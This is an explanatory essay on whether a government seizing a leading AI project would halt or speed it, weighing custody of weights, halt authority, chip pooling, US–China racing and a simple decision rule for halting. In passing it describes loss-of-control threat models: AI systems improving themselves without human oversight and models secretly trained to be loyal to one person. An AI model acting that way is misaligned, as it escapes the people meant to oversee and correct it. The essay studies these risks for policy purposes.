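# Would a government takeover of a leading AI project halt it or accelerate it?

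## What does it mean for a government to take over an AI project?

A government takes over an artificial intelligence (AI) project when it gains the power to decide what the project does. It may seize or buy the company behind the project, or leave the company with its owners and direct it through contracts, licences and orders. As of late 2026, the leading American AI companies are still in private hands, though politicians, activists and technology executives now openly discuss how long that will last.

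People use the word "nationalization" for two different kinds of government takeover, which obscures most of their disagreement. Some want the state to seize an AI project and shut it down if AI development runs out of control. Others fear that officials would run the project themselves, faster and in secret, as the United States did with the atomic bomb.

### What a government would be taking

A frontier AI project is a company or state programme that builds the most capable AI models of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. It makes a model in a training run, a long computation in which many thousands of specialised chips adjust an enormous set of numbers until the model performs well. These numbers are called the model weights. A thief or a government would want them because anyone who has them and enough computers can run the model.

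A government would not need to seize much to run a model that a project had already trained. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a single cluster of only a few can run it afterwards. The weights of the top openly published models take up about a terabyte, so they would fit on an ordinary consumer hard drive.

The subject is urgent because of a possible intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems doing the research that improves them. In June 2026, Anthropic warned that its systems might soon be able to improve themselves without human oversight, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*. Such a warning gives a government a reason to stop the project, but also a reason to want it for itself before a rival has a similar one.

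### Four powers

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) breaks nationalization down into custody, release authority, access controls and "ultimate decision rights". This breakdown is useful, but "decision rights" combines the power to run a project with the power to stop it, and the whole dispute over takeovers depends on the difference. Clearer categories are custody of the weights, control of release, operating authority and halt authority.

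Custody means possession of the weights or a copy of them. A state with custody can guard a model against theft, test it, or use it. Taking custody does not by itself stop the project, since the company may still have its own copy. Even a government that took the weights to destroy them would have trouble proving that it had done so. Barnett explains that ordinary training spreads copies across many chips and saves more along the way, and he calls verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem.

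Control of release is the power to decide who outside the project may use a finished model, and when. The US government exercised this power in June 2026, when it temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's model Fable 5. Such a restriction does not in itself prevent the company from training a successor.

Halt authority is the legal and practical power to stop the project and keep it stopped. Legal power alone is not enough, because an order has little effect if the staff can ignore it or another agency can restart the work a month later. Operating authority goes much further, since whoever has it runs the project, sets its goals and uses what it makes.

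A government can have some of these powers without the others. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), that would require developers of the largest models to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and weights on request. A developer that refused could not deploy its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. But the bill defines "deploy" as giving access to a model outside the developer's own custody, so a company that complied could keep training new models and using them internally. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) points out this gap. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit in Berkeley where Barnett also works.) The Department would therefore get custody of a copy and some control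 over release, but neither operating authority nor halt authority.

### From disclosure to ownership

Governments seldom acquire such powers all at once. Soft nationalization is the gradual growth of state control over private AI companies through rules, contracts and orders, without a change of owner. On this account, an American government would add measures one at a time as its worries about national security grew, and would take full ownership only when milder measures had failed.

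The process starts with disclosure. An executive order that President Biden signed in 2023 required companies to tell the government about plans to train models above a set amount of computation, and to share their safety test results. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the order never required any specific test and was reversed in January 2025. President Trump's order of June 2, 2026 is even weaker, since it asks companies to submit advanced models for a 30-day government review before release but lets them decline.

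Under conditional permission, a company needs the state's agreement before it can start a large training run, sell a model to certain customers or publish a model's weights, much as a drug maker needs approval before it can sell a drug.

The next step is operating control, in which the government goes beyond granting or refusing approval and directs some of the work itself. It sets up classified work inside the company, moves selected models into secure facilities and uses part of the company's computing capacity for its own purposes. It might also appoint directors or managers. This resembles the defence industry, where firms have private shareholders but depend on the state as a customer and work under its security rules. The Cairo Review describes this kind of arrangement as more likely in the United States than outright ownership, because buying or seizing the companies would raise questions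 of compensation, liability, intellectual property and constitutional law that nobody could settle quickly.

Finally, ownership is less decisive than it sounds, because a government can control much of what an AI company does without owning any of it, and a partial stake may give it no say at all. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimates that the Trump administration already holds stakes in roughly 20 private companies, according to Lichtenberg. One of them is the chipmaker Intel, but holding shares in Intel does not mean running its factories.

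The steps measure how much control a state has, not how it will use that control. A regulator who can refuse training runs could halt a company by refusing all of them, even if the state neither owned nor operated it, while a state that owned every share could let the work continue as before.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct private industry for national defence, including by controlling the distribution of materials and services that a defence effort needs. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a government could use the Act to claim so much computing power for its own project that nobody else could carry out a frontier training run. That would halt all other work at the frontier while the government's project continued, without any company changing hands. She adds that whether this is feasible is disputed, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

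### What counts as a halt

A halt is a permanent or lasting stop to the development of more capable models. In a slowdown, development goes on, but each new model arrives later. Continuation means that the people in charge change but the pace stays about the same. Acceleration means that the pace increases. Each outcome is defined relative to what the project would have done if the state had left it alone, which nobody can observe.

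In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) use "Halt" to mean a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI. It would last until researchers have good grounds to think that progress can resume without catastrophe, which might take decades. They call the technical, legal and institutional means of imposing a Halt an "Off Switch". A government that closes a single project does much less, since projects elsewhere continue, but it does halt that project. Many people doubt that a government would do even that.

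A government can also withdraw a finished model from its users. The company loses customers, but it can use the idle chips for its next training run. Barnett describes the reverse, a regime in which states would prohibit training runs above a set size but let people keep using existing models that were not catastrophically dangerous. This would spare the public most of the losses from a halt.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) distinguishes the capacities to restrict training, inference (running a finished model) and post-training (adjusting a model further after its main training run). Which of these a government needs depends on when it acts. Once a dangerous model exists, a ban on training runs comes too late for that model, so the government has to control inference, which takes place on clusters far smaller and easier to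 hide than those used for training.

The line between using a model and developing one disappears when models can do AI research. Such a model could find better methods just by running, without a new training run for an inspector to notice. A government that banned training but let the model keep working on its own successor would halt very little. Human research raises the same problem more slowly. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year, so a limit on the size of training runs protects less over time. He concludes that restraint lasting more than a few months would also need some restriction on research. A government that seized a project to halt it would therefore have to decide what to do about the researchers and the models already running, as well as the next training run.

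### One act, opposite purposes

S. 2938, a bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would among other things task the Department of Energy with drawing up options, "including potential nationalization", for "preventing or managing" the development of artificial superintelligence. The term roughly means AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work and could alter itself to escape their control. Preventing its development would mean a halt, while managing it implies that someone keeps building, and after nationalization that would be the state. The senators did not choose between the two, and perhaps they did not need to in a bill that only asks for options.

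Commentators have seen nationalization both as a way to speed up AI development and as a way to slow it down. MIRI's post on the bill welcomed nationalization being "on the table" as a sign that the senators took superintelligence seriously. Yet Barnett and Scher, also at MIRI, rate a US national project that races for advanced AI as carrying a high risk of war and of losing control of the systems, and they rate both risks as low under their Halt. Senator Marsha Blackburn took up the idea in a draft bill of her own in 2026. *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, seems to see state control as slowing AI development, since it counts a study of nationalization among the bill's provisions that would undermine American technological leadership.

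The top recommendation in the *2024 Report to Congress* of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commission described AGI as AI at least as good as people at all mental tasks. It wanted multiyear government contracts for the leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and a "DX rating" for what they needed, which marks national priority in the Pentagon's system for allocating supplies. All twelve members voted for the report. The recommendation was meant to accelerate AGI development, and it did not call for the government to own any of the companies.

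Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at an AI company, made a similar forecast in *IV. The Project* (2024), a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He predicted a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. It might be organised through defence contracts or a joint venture, with the companies merging more or less "voluntarily" and a few hundred researchers moving to a secure site. He argued that only the state could keep the model weights from Chinese spies and provide a sane chain of command, and that the United States needed both to win.

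Aschenbrenner did think the project might want to use some of its lead over the next project to solve safety problems. His example was a three-month delay to the next training run, which officials would have to weigh against reports that China had stolen the weights and was racing ahead. Such a delay would slow the project without halting it, and those reports might lead officials to shorten it.

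By 2026, some arguments for public ownership had little to do with either racing or stopping. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) proposed that the government take over the two companies if investors abandoned them. It would run their research like national laboratories and their computers like public utilities, limit training according to its cost and benefit to the public, and drop the pursuit of AGI. This might well slow development, but the plan is not meant to halt it, since Schneier and Sanders want to rescue the companies because their products are "too valuable to let die".

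The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, likened AI to a weapon of mass destruction controlled by a few oligarchs. In a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he made clear that he wanted the government to use the Defense Production Act to seize the companies without compensation, and called this a matter of sovereignty. He cited an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. But after taking control, the government would still have to decide whether to dismantle the AI or build a more powerful version.

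Money is a motive too. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in June 2026 that the largest AI firms hand over half their stock to a public fund, which would pay dividends to Americans and give them votes and seats on the boards. Days later Trump said that the government might take stakes in AI firms. Adam Thierer, who opposes all such schemes, complained in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that people always demand political control of a new technology in the name of safety, security, jobs or shared wealth. He is right at least that the motives vary. Someone who wants dividends from an AI company needs it to keep selling, while someone who wants it for national defence will probably want it to keep improving.

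People who support a takeover may disagree about what should follow it, so the question needs to be narrower. Suppose a government concludes that development at a leading AI project is out of control, or soon will be, and acquires operating authority over the project. Does the development of more capable models there stop permanently? If it continues, is it slower than it would have been under the company, about the same, or faster? Would the answer change if the law gave the authority to halt development to someone other than the officials who run the project?

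## Would state control by itself make development faster or slower?

State control would affect the speed of an AI project even if the officials who took it over had no opinion on whether it should continue. A government can get chips and electricity that a company would have to wait for, but it also has slow procedures for approving people to work on secret projects and for spending public money. The net effect depends a good deal on whether the state takes over one company or all of them.

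### Chips, money and electricity

The largest possible gain comes from pooling computing power. American AI companies each train models on their own chips, so even the biggest training run uses only a fraction of what the country has. Berg and Ho estimated in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (2025) that a single organisation with all of these chips would have four to five times the computing power of the largest existing project. The computation used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, so pooling alone would make larger runs possible about a year sooner.

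Berg and Ho also considered a national project with a budget like that of the Apollo programme, which at its peak took about 0.8% of US economic output, or $244 billion a year in today's terms. They calculated that by the end of 2027 such a project could carry out a training run about 500 times larger than any before July 2025, which would put the project about two years ahead of the existing trend.

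Public money contributes less to this result than one might expect. Berg and Ho note that their Apollo-sized budget would buy about as many chips as American companies were already on course to buy. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by Harris and Harris of the firm Gladstone AI, puts the largest cloud companies' infrastructure spending for that year at $300 billion, most of it for AI. That was equal to almost a fifth of the federal government's discretionary spending. Harris and Harris doubt that the government could fund a whole superintelligence project, and suggest promising private investors a share of the returns to keep them interested. A takeover that scared those investors away might leave the project with less money than before.

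The government has a clearer advantage in getting electricity and equipment quickly. The training run that Berg and Ho describe would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average, and a power plant of even half that size normally takes about five years to build. But officials could use the Defense Production Act to put the project's equipment orders ahead of everyone else's, or to requisition power from nearby plants. The Manhattan Project had a similar priority rating, and its managers forced homeowners to move. Berg and Ho expect that, with such exemptions from the rules companies must follow, the project would run short of chips before it ran short of electricity.

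But pooling is a one-off gain. Once the project has everyone's chips, further growth in its computing power depends on how fast factories can make more. Researchers also cannot make full use of a huge increase in computing power immediately, because they run a series of smaller experiments before risking a very large training run, and these take time. Berg and Ho suspect that this is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer to train than expected.

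A government that seized only one leading company would not get even the one-off gain. It would have the chips the company already had, and could get more only by taking them from other companies and their customers.

### Clearances and committees

State control would slow the project mainly through its effects on researchers. Harris and Harris, who interviewed more than 100 specialists, think a government-backed project would have to question researchers about their families and travel, monitor their communications and inspect their personal phones and laptops. It would also have to move research to secure sites, preferably far from cities. They want the United States to reach superintelligence before China, yet accept that these measures would slow research and deter some researchers from joining.

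A senior researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half of the researchers at the leading American companies come from abroad, many of them from China. A project that admitted only people with an ordinary security clearance would therefore lose many of its best staff, at least for a while. Harris and Harris recommend a faster clearance process and a much larger programme for admitting foreign scientists.

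Clearance is still a bottleneck for the US government. In September 2026, the federal cybersecurity agency was trying to rebuild its workforce while about 250 recruits waited for clearance (DiMolfetta, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*, 2026). That is roughly as many people as Aschenbrenner imagined on the research staff of a national AGI project. The delays may shrink, since officials at the agency that vets federal staff claim that AI is cutting background checks from "months to hours" (DiMolfetta, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, 2026). But even with quicker checks, the project would still have to decide what to do about a brilliant researcher whose parents live in Shanghai.

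Even if everyone had a security clearance, officials might manage the work badly. Most of the energy, defence and national security specialists whom Harris and Harris consulted, including some inside the government, doubted that it would run such a project well day to day. Frontier research changes quickly, and its managers have to commit people and money on short notice. Federal agencies usually have to spend their money within the fiscal year or lose it, so the project would need a special arrangement with Congress to keep unspent money. Harris and Harris conclude that the government should supervise and secure the project but leave most of the research to the companies.

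### Do states run software projects badly?

Adam Thierer argues in his R Street Institute essay against nationalization that competition is how an industry discovers which ideas work. He points out that a few years ago the public had never heard of some of today's leading AI companies. Under state control, he argues, officials would choose which companies and technical approaches to support, and companies would focus on pleasing officials. The economist Tyler Cowen argued in a March 2026 column that nationalization would hand the lead to America's competitors. According to TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), his reasons were that private companies built the strongest models and that governments have usually failed to scale up advanced software.

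Examples of bad government software are easy for critics to find, but they are weak evidence about a takeover. The Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* points to the federal tax agency, which recently needed billions of dollars to update its systems, partly because they used a programming language that private companies have all but abandoned. The agency had to replace its own old systems, whereas a government that seized a frontier AI project would start with the company's working code, chips and staff. Schneier and Sanders, who want public ownership, cite a long American record of fostering technology for the public good, from space to telecommunications.

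Thierer and Cowen's argument is more convincing when applied to new ideas than to the next training run. A seized project could follow its existing plans for some time, and with more chips it might carry them out sooner. The loss of outside competitors would matter more later, once the project needed a method that nobody inside it had thought of.

Automation could weaken the argument further. In early 2025, staff at the leading companies told Harris and Harris that AI wrote as much as half of their code, and the share has risen since. If AI systems also do most of the research, a project will depend less on recruiting people and getting them security clearances, and more on having enough chips to run those systems. So during an intelligence explosion, a state project's usual weaknesses would probably matter less, and its power to requisition computers would probably matter more.

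### The Genesis Mission

The United States has a large state-led AI programme, though it did not start with a takeover. The White House launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 and put the Department of Energy in charge. The programme aims to use AI to double the productivity of science within a decade, as Zhang reports in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). It combines the national laboratories' supercomputers, experimental facilities and data in one system, according to the department's *The Genesis Mission Platform*.

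The department has moved fairly quickly by government standards. It received more than 5,000 proposals, a record according to the programme's head, Darío Gil (Axios, *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026). It announced the first awards in July 2026, eight months after the launch. By then federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion (Stan, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, 2026). By October the programme had 297 projects (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026).

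These figures show that the government can hand out money and share its computers quickly when it wants to speed something up, but not whether the funded scientists are making discoveries any faster. The programme is also small compared with the private industry, since $5 billion is less than 2% of what the largest cloud companies expected to spend on infrastructure in 2025 alone. It relies on that industry too. EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* (2026) notes that Nvidia has committed computing resources and expertise.

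The programme has some of the political problems that Thierer would expect. Gil has denied reports that his office is diverting other research funds to Genesis, and he told Axios that the programme needs more money from Congress and a bipartisan law if it is to last. Still, Genesis mostly applies AI to scientific problems, so it is poor evidence of how officials would run a company that builds frontier models.

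### One project or several?

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson considered how moving all Western AGI development into one project would affect racing, the concentration of power and security. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, and they describe the paper as a "rough research note". They concluded that it is "very unclear" whether centralisation would be good or bad.

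A single project would have no Western competitor, so its managers would have less reason to sacrifice safety for speed. Hadshar and Davidson doubt this effect is large. Teams inside the project might still race each other, and a government could restrain competing companies by regulation without merging them. Competition also helps safety in some ways, because companies scrutinise each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and make safer products if customers can tell the difference.

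They worry most that a single project would concentrate power. It would have little commercial reason to share its best systems, so the rest of the world would have much weaker AI than the project. It would also be closer to the government, and few people outside it would have the expertise to notice if someone had secretly trained its models to be loyal to one person. Law could limit these dangers, for instance by confining the project to basic training and safety tests while private companies adapted and sold its models. But the people in charge could drop such a rule later, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling to survive.

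The effect on security is uncertain too. One project would have fewer systems to defend than several companies, and the government could help protect it. But it would also attract more determined attacks, perhaps earlier. If it grew large enough, its buildings and employees might give spies more ways in than several smaller companies would.

Hadshar and Davidson tentatively guess that centralisation would do more harm than good, because it concentrates power. They say they could be wrong if several companies prove impossible to secure, if regulation fails to calm the race between them, or if China would not speed up much in response. They put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, below 10%. Someone who thinks the chance is much higher, as Barnett and Scher do, might accept more concentration of power if it made such a catastrophe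 less likely.

### Speeding up in order to pause

Hadshar and Davidson point out that a faster American project could end up racing less, because a bigger lead over China would let it pause at the most dangerous stage without falling behind. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States needs 12 months to build a dangerously capable model and China needs 18. The table shows what happens if a takeover changes the speed of one country or both.

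| Illustrative case | US arrives | China arrives | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No takeover | 12 months | 18 months | 6 months |
| Only the US becomes 25% faster | 9.6 months | 18 months | 8.4 months |
| Both become 25% faster | 9.6 months | 14.4 months | 4.8 months |
| Only the US becomes 25% slower | 16 months | 18 months | 2 months |

If only the United States speeds up, its lead grows by 2.4 months. It gains no time overall, because a pause that keeps it ahead of China still has to end by month 18. The takeover moves 2.4 months from before the dangerous model exists to after it. Hadshar and Davidson consider the later period especially valuable for safety work, presumably because researchers could then study the systems that pose the danger.

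If China speeds up as much as the United States does, the lead shrinks and both countries have less time to prepare. Even a smaller Chinese speedup, of a little over 15%, would cancel the benefit, and Hadshar and Davidson expect China to accelerate. Chinese spies could also erase the lead in training by stealing the model weights, however fast the American project had been.

A larger lead would give officials the chance to pause, but they might not take it. Hadshar and Davidson warn that officials who had justified the takeover as a way to beat China might find it politically harder to slow down at the crucial moment, even with a larger lead.

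### Is one project easier to halt?

Barnett and Scher give the main argument that centralisation would make a halt easier. If one project did all the frontier work in the United States, a government that wanted to slow or stop it would have fewer developers to coordinate. No company would have to worry about a competitor carrying on. The project could also reassign its staff to design the technology needed to enforce a halt elsewhere.

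A government may not need a takeover to get much of this benefit. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that companies could remain separate but be required to get approval from a central body before training significantly more capable models.

Barnett and Scher still oppose a US national project, because it might race through an intelligence explosion and leave its staff little time to notice that something was wrong. If the main safety problems take years or decades to solve, a lead of 8.4 months would be far too short. They list bureaucracy among the things that might make the project race less, so the slowness that Thierer considers a drawback of state control could offer some protection.

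Barnett and Scher identify two open research questions: how the project's leaders would recognise that they should abandon the race, and who should have the authority to make that decision. They add that the people in power might have to give up that power.

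## When would a government holding the project choose to stop it?

A government might seize an AI project because its development had become dangerous and still decide to continue it. Officials would have to weigh the danger of continuing against the danger that someone else would build the same thing. They would also have a model that military and intelligence agencies would want to use, and probably to improve.

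### Reasons to keep going

The most obvious reason for a government not to stop the project is fear of a rival. At an AI summit in July 2025, the US Interior Secretary, Doug Burgum, named Iran getting a nuclear weapon and "losing the A.I. arms race" as two existential threats to the country. Climate Power's *Trump's Plan to Sabotage America's AI Race* quotes the remark to criticise his energy policy. An official who believes this will see a halt as a danger in its own right.

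People who want to slow AI development often share some of the fear of leaving it to rivals. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for companies to improve their models more slowly, but *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) also warned that not building the technology might leave it to authoritarian powers.

The temptation to race could grow suddenly. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, point out that the United States could not have built an atomic bomb by 1935, however much it spent, because the physics was too immature. By 1942 scientists had broken the problem into parts that engineers could work on side by side, so more money could speed up the work. Levin and Maas expect that once AGI reaches a similar stage, each government would reason that if it could sprint to AGI, so could the other side. It might then start at once, even if it was unsure that the science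 was ready. They add that this could happen even if no government had wanted AGI for conquest.

A government would probably take over the project at about the time its models can nearly improve themselves, because a sprint would then look likely to succeed.

The seized model would be valuable in itself. In 2026 the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to its Mythos model from roughly 50 companies to about 120. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, officials thought the model was good enough at developing cyberattacks to threaten national security. A government that held such a model could use it against foreign networks.

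The government could keep using the model after a halt, but the model's military value would decline as defenders repaired the flaws it had found and rivals trained equally good models. In July 2026, a joint British and American assessment of cyberattack ability gave Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, a score of 32.2%, while the top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). An intelligence agency with an advantage like that would probably want the next model so that it could keep its lead.

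The agency running the project would gain money, staff and influence by continuing, while everyone would share the harm from a catastrophe. Its officials would also have reason to fear public blame if they halted the project and China finished first, whereas they would look shrewd if they took a large risk and avoided disaster.

### Comparing the risks

A simple decision rule shows how these considerations fit together. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and it uses five quantities:

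- *r* is the chance of catastrophe if the state continues.
- *q* is the chance that someone else finishes if the state halts.
- *s* is the chance of catastrophe if someone else finishes.
- *D* is the loss from a catastrophe.
- *L* is the loss if a rival finishes safely.

The government's expected loss is *rD* if it continues and *q*[*sD* + (1 − *s*)*L*] if it halts. After halting, it loses only if someone else finishes, which brings either a catastrophe or a rival's victory. Halting is better when *q* is less than *rD* / [*sD* + (1 − *s*)*L*].

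Suppose *r* = 0.2, *s* = 0.3, *D* = 100 and *L* = 40. The expected loss from continuing is then 20. The expected loss from halting would be 58 if someone else were certain to finish, so halting is better only if *q*, the chance that someone else finishes, is below about 0.34. If the government minds a rival's victory less, so that *L* is 10, the threshold rises to about 0.54.

The table shows the threshold for *q* at several levels of danger, with *s* and *D* unchanged.

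| Chance of catastrophe if the state continues (*r*) | Halt if *q* is below, when *L* = 40 | Halt if *q* is below, when *L* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| 0.4 | 0.69 | Always halt |
| 0.6 | Always halt | Always halt |

People who agree about what China would do can therefore still disagree about whether to halt. An official who put *r* at 0.1, the top of Hadshar and Davidson's range, and *L* at 40 would choose to halt only if they were at least 83% sure that nobody else would finish. Someone who thought catastrophe more likely than not might halt even if a rival was certain to continue.

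The decision also depends on what officials think of their rivals. If they think a rival is certain to finish and would be exactly as careful as they are, halting always looks worse than continuing, because the risk of catastrophe stays the same and they also lose the race. If they think they are more careful than the rival, they have a further reason to continue. Officials in Washington and Beijing could both believe they are the more careful side, and at least one group would be wrong.

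The rule leaves out the benefits of success, treating a safe, finished state project as no better than a world in which nobody finishes. Suppose success is worth 10 to the officials deciding. The average loss from continuing then falls from 20 to 12, and with *L* at 40 they should halt only if *q* is below about 0.21. If success is worth 25 to them, they should never halt. An agency that expects a bigger budget and better weapons from the project may therefore continue when the public, with the same estimate of the danger, would prefer it to stop.

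### How a state differs from a company

*L* is probably higher for a state than for a company, at least when the rival is foreign. A company that loses the race may lose its business, but its owners and staff go on living under the same government. A government that loses to a foreign rival may fear losing a war, or its freedom to refuse the rival's demands. Anthropic, in a paper on the US and China in 2028, argues that democracies must lead because the leading systems can shape the rules and norms for AI. If another American company finished first, the government could regulate it or take it over too.

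Some commentators think that governments exaggerate *L*. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks how a marginal advantage in AI models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances also matter. The Cipher Brief calls a lead of a few months almost meaningless militarily, because armed forces take years to absorb AI.

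These arguments are strongest if AI keeps improving gradually. In an intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months might give a country a much larger advantage than it does now, and armed forces might not need years to adopt AI if the AI could do much of the work of adoption. A government would be especially likely to consider a takeover in those circumstances.

A large stock of chips gives the United States some protection if it loses its lead. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. If the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces. This is a good reason to doubt that China would dominate as soon as it caught up. The extra computing power would protect the United States less if China's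 model were much better than any American one.

A state can also do more than a company to lower *q*. A company that stops cannot order its competitors to stop, but a government could deny them all permission for large training runs. Abu Baker (2026) argues in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* that the first stage of an American slowdown would require only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to coordinate.

The government can make it harder for foreign rivals to get computing power. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licences meant to restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI usually leaves six months between major releases, but expects to need a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing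 power.

The government could also negotiate. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) urges Washington to secure Chinese restraint in return for its own. Such an agreement would lower *q* on both sides if each could verify that the other was complying. In the example with *L* at 40, a government that began with *q* at 0.8 would have to cut it by more than half before halting made sense, and closing the seized project would not do that by itself.

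### What happens if only the leader stops?

If the government halts only the leading project, another will take the lead, and in the United States that would happen almost immediately. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If the government closed one of them, the other two would continue, and researchers from the closed lab might join them and bring what they knew.

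Suppose the leader is 12 months from a dangerously capable model, the next two American companies are 13 and 15 months away, and the closest Chinese company is 18 months away. Halting the leader alone delays the first dangerous model by one month. Halting all three American companies delays it by six months, if the Chinese company keeps to its schedule.

The real gap between the United States and China seems to be about that size. According to the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, put it at about six months in October 2026, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). In November, Dan Wang estimated six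 to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

One recent release fits these estimates well. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, with a score of 162 on Epoch's index. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had first exceeded that score on April 23, exactly six months earlier, according to a reply to Abu Baker.

China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the difference in performance at only about 3%, the lowest on record. That does not necessarily conflict with a six-month lead, since a small difference in score can take months to close. But all these comparisons rely on models that people outside the companies can test. A security specialist told The Cipher Brief that China has unreleased models, so outsiders cannot be sure how capable they are. American companies have them too.

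China also has many more companies that could continue the work if one failed. Gul describes dozens of Chinese developers of competitive models, including the food-delivery company Meituan, which trained its model entirely on Chinese chips. He concludes that the country has "no single point of failure". A Chinese government that wanted to halt AI development would have the same trouble as the American one, with more projects to stop.

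Projects without frontier models of their own could start from open-weight models, which anyone can download and no government can recall once they have been downloaded. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

### Would the followers keep up their speed?

Officials cannot tell from the current gap how quickly China would advance if the United States stopped. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese AI capability into what China produces itself and what it gets from the United States. The American part includes smuggled chips, stolen secrets and distillation (training a model on the answers of a more capable one).

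Distillation is common enough to affect the decision. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that Chinese organisations were using the output of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). If all American companies stopped improving their models, Chinese developers would eventually run out of better ones to copy.

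Better protection against distillation may already be slowing Z.AI, a Chinese developer. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that its next flagship model was late, partly because American companies had made distillation harder. The new restrictions on chips could delay the model into 2027. Z.AI has still continued development, and in the meantime released a smaller model that it said could match others about three times its size.

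This strengthens the case for halting all the American projects together, because the delay could then be longer than the current lead. It is a much weaker argument for halting only one company's project, since Chinese developers could keep learning from the other two companies.

Parrack instead proposes a slowdown he calls pacing. The companies would do frontier research below full speed while people kept using the finished models. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, and that this lets it do research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. The United States could therefore give up some of its lead to improve safety, then match China's pace with only part of its chips.

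Officials who accept these figures may well prefer pacing to a halt, because pacing gives them time for safety work without requiring them to trust China. But the dangerous project would continue, and its managers would still have to recognise when the slower pace was too fast.

### Racing to the precipice

The analysis so far has assumed a fixed chance of catastrophe for each project, but that chance depends partly on how hard the projects are racing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a mathematical game in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI.

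Each team in the game has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called *µ*. The team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The chance that this AI is safe equals the winner's safety level. If it is not safe, all the teams suffer a disaster.

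A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between the teams. If *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. *L*/*D* in the earlier decision rule has the same meaning, so *L* = 40 and *D* = 100 correspond to an enmity of 0.4.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In one case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of *n* teams reduces its safety level by a small amount *x*, its chance of winning rises by *x*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *e* times the safety level. But the team would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases it has added *x* to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when the safety level is *µ*/(*en*),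 so that is the equilibrium level, capped at 1.

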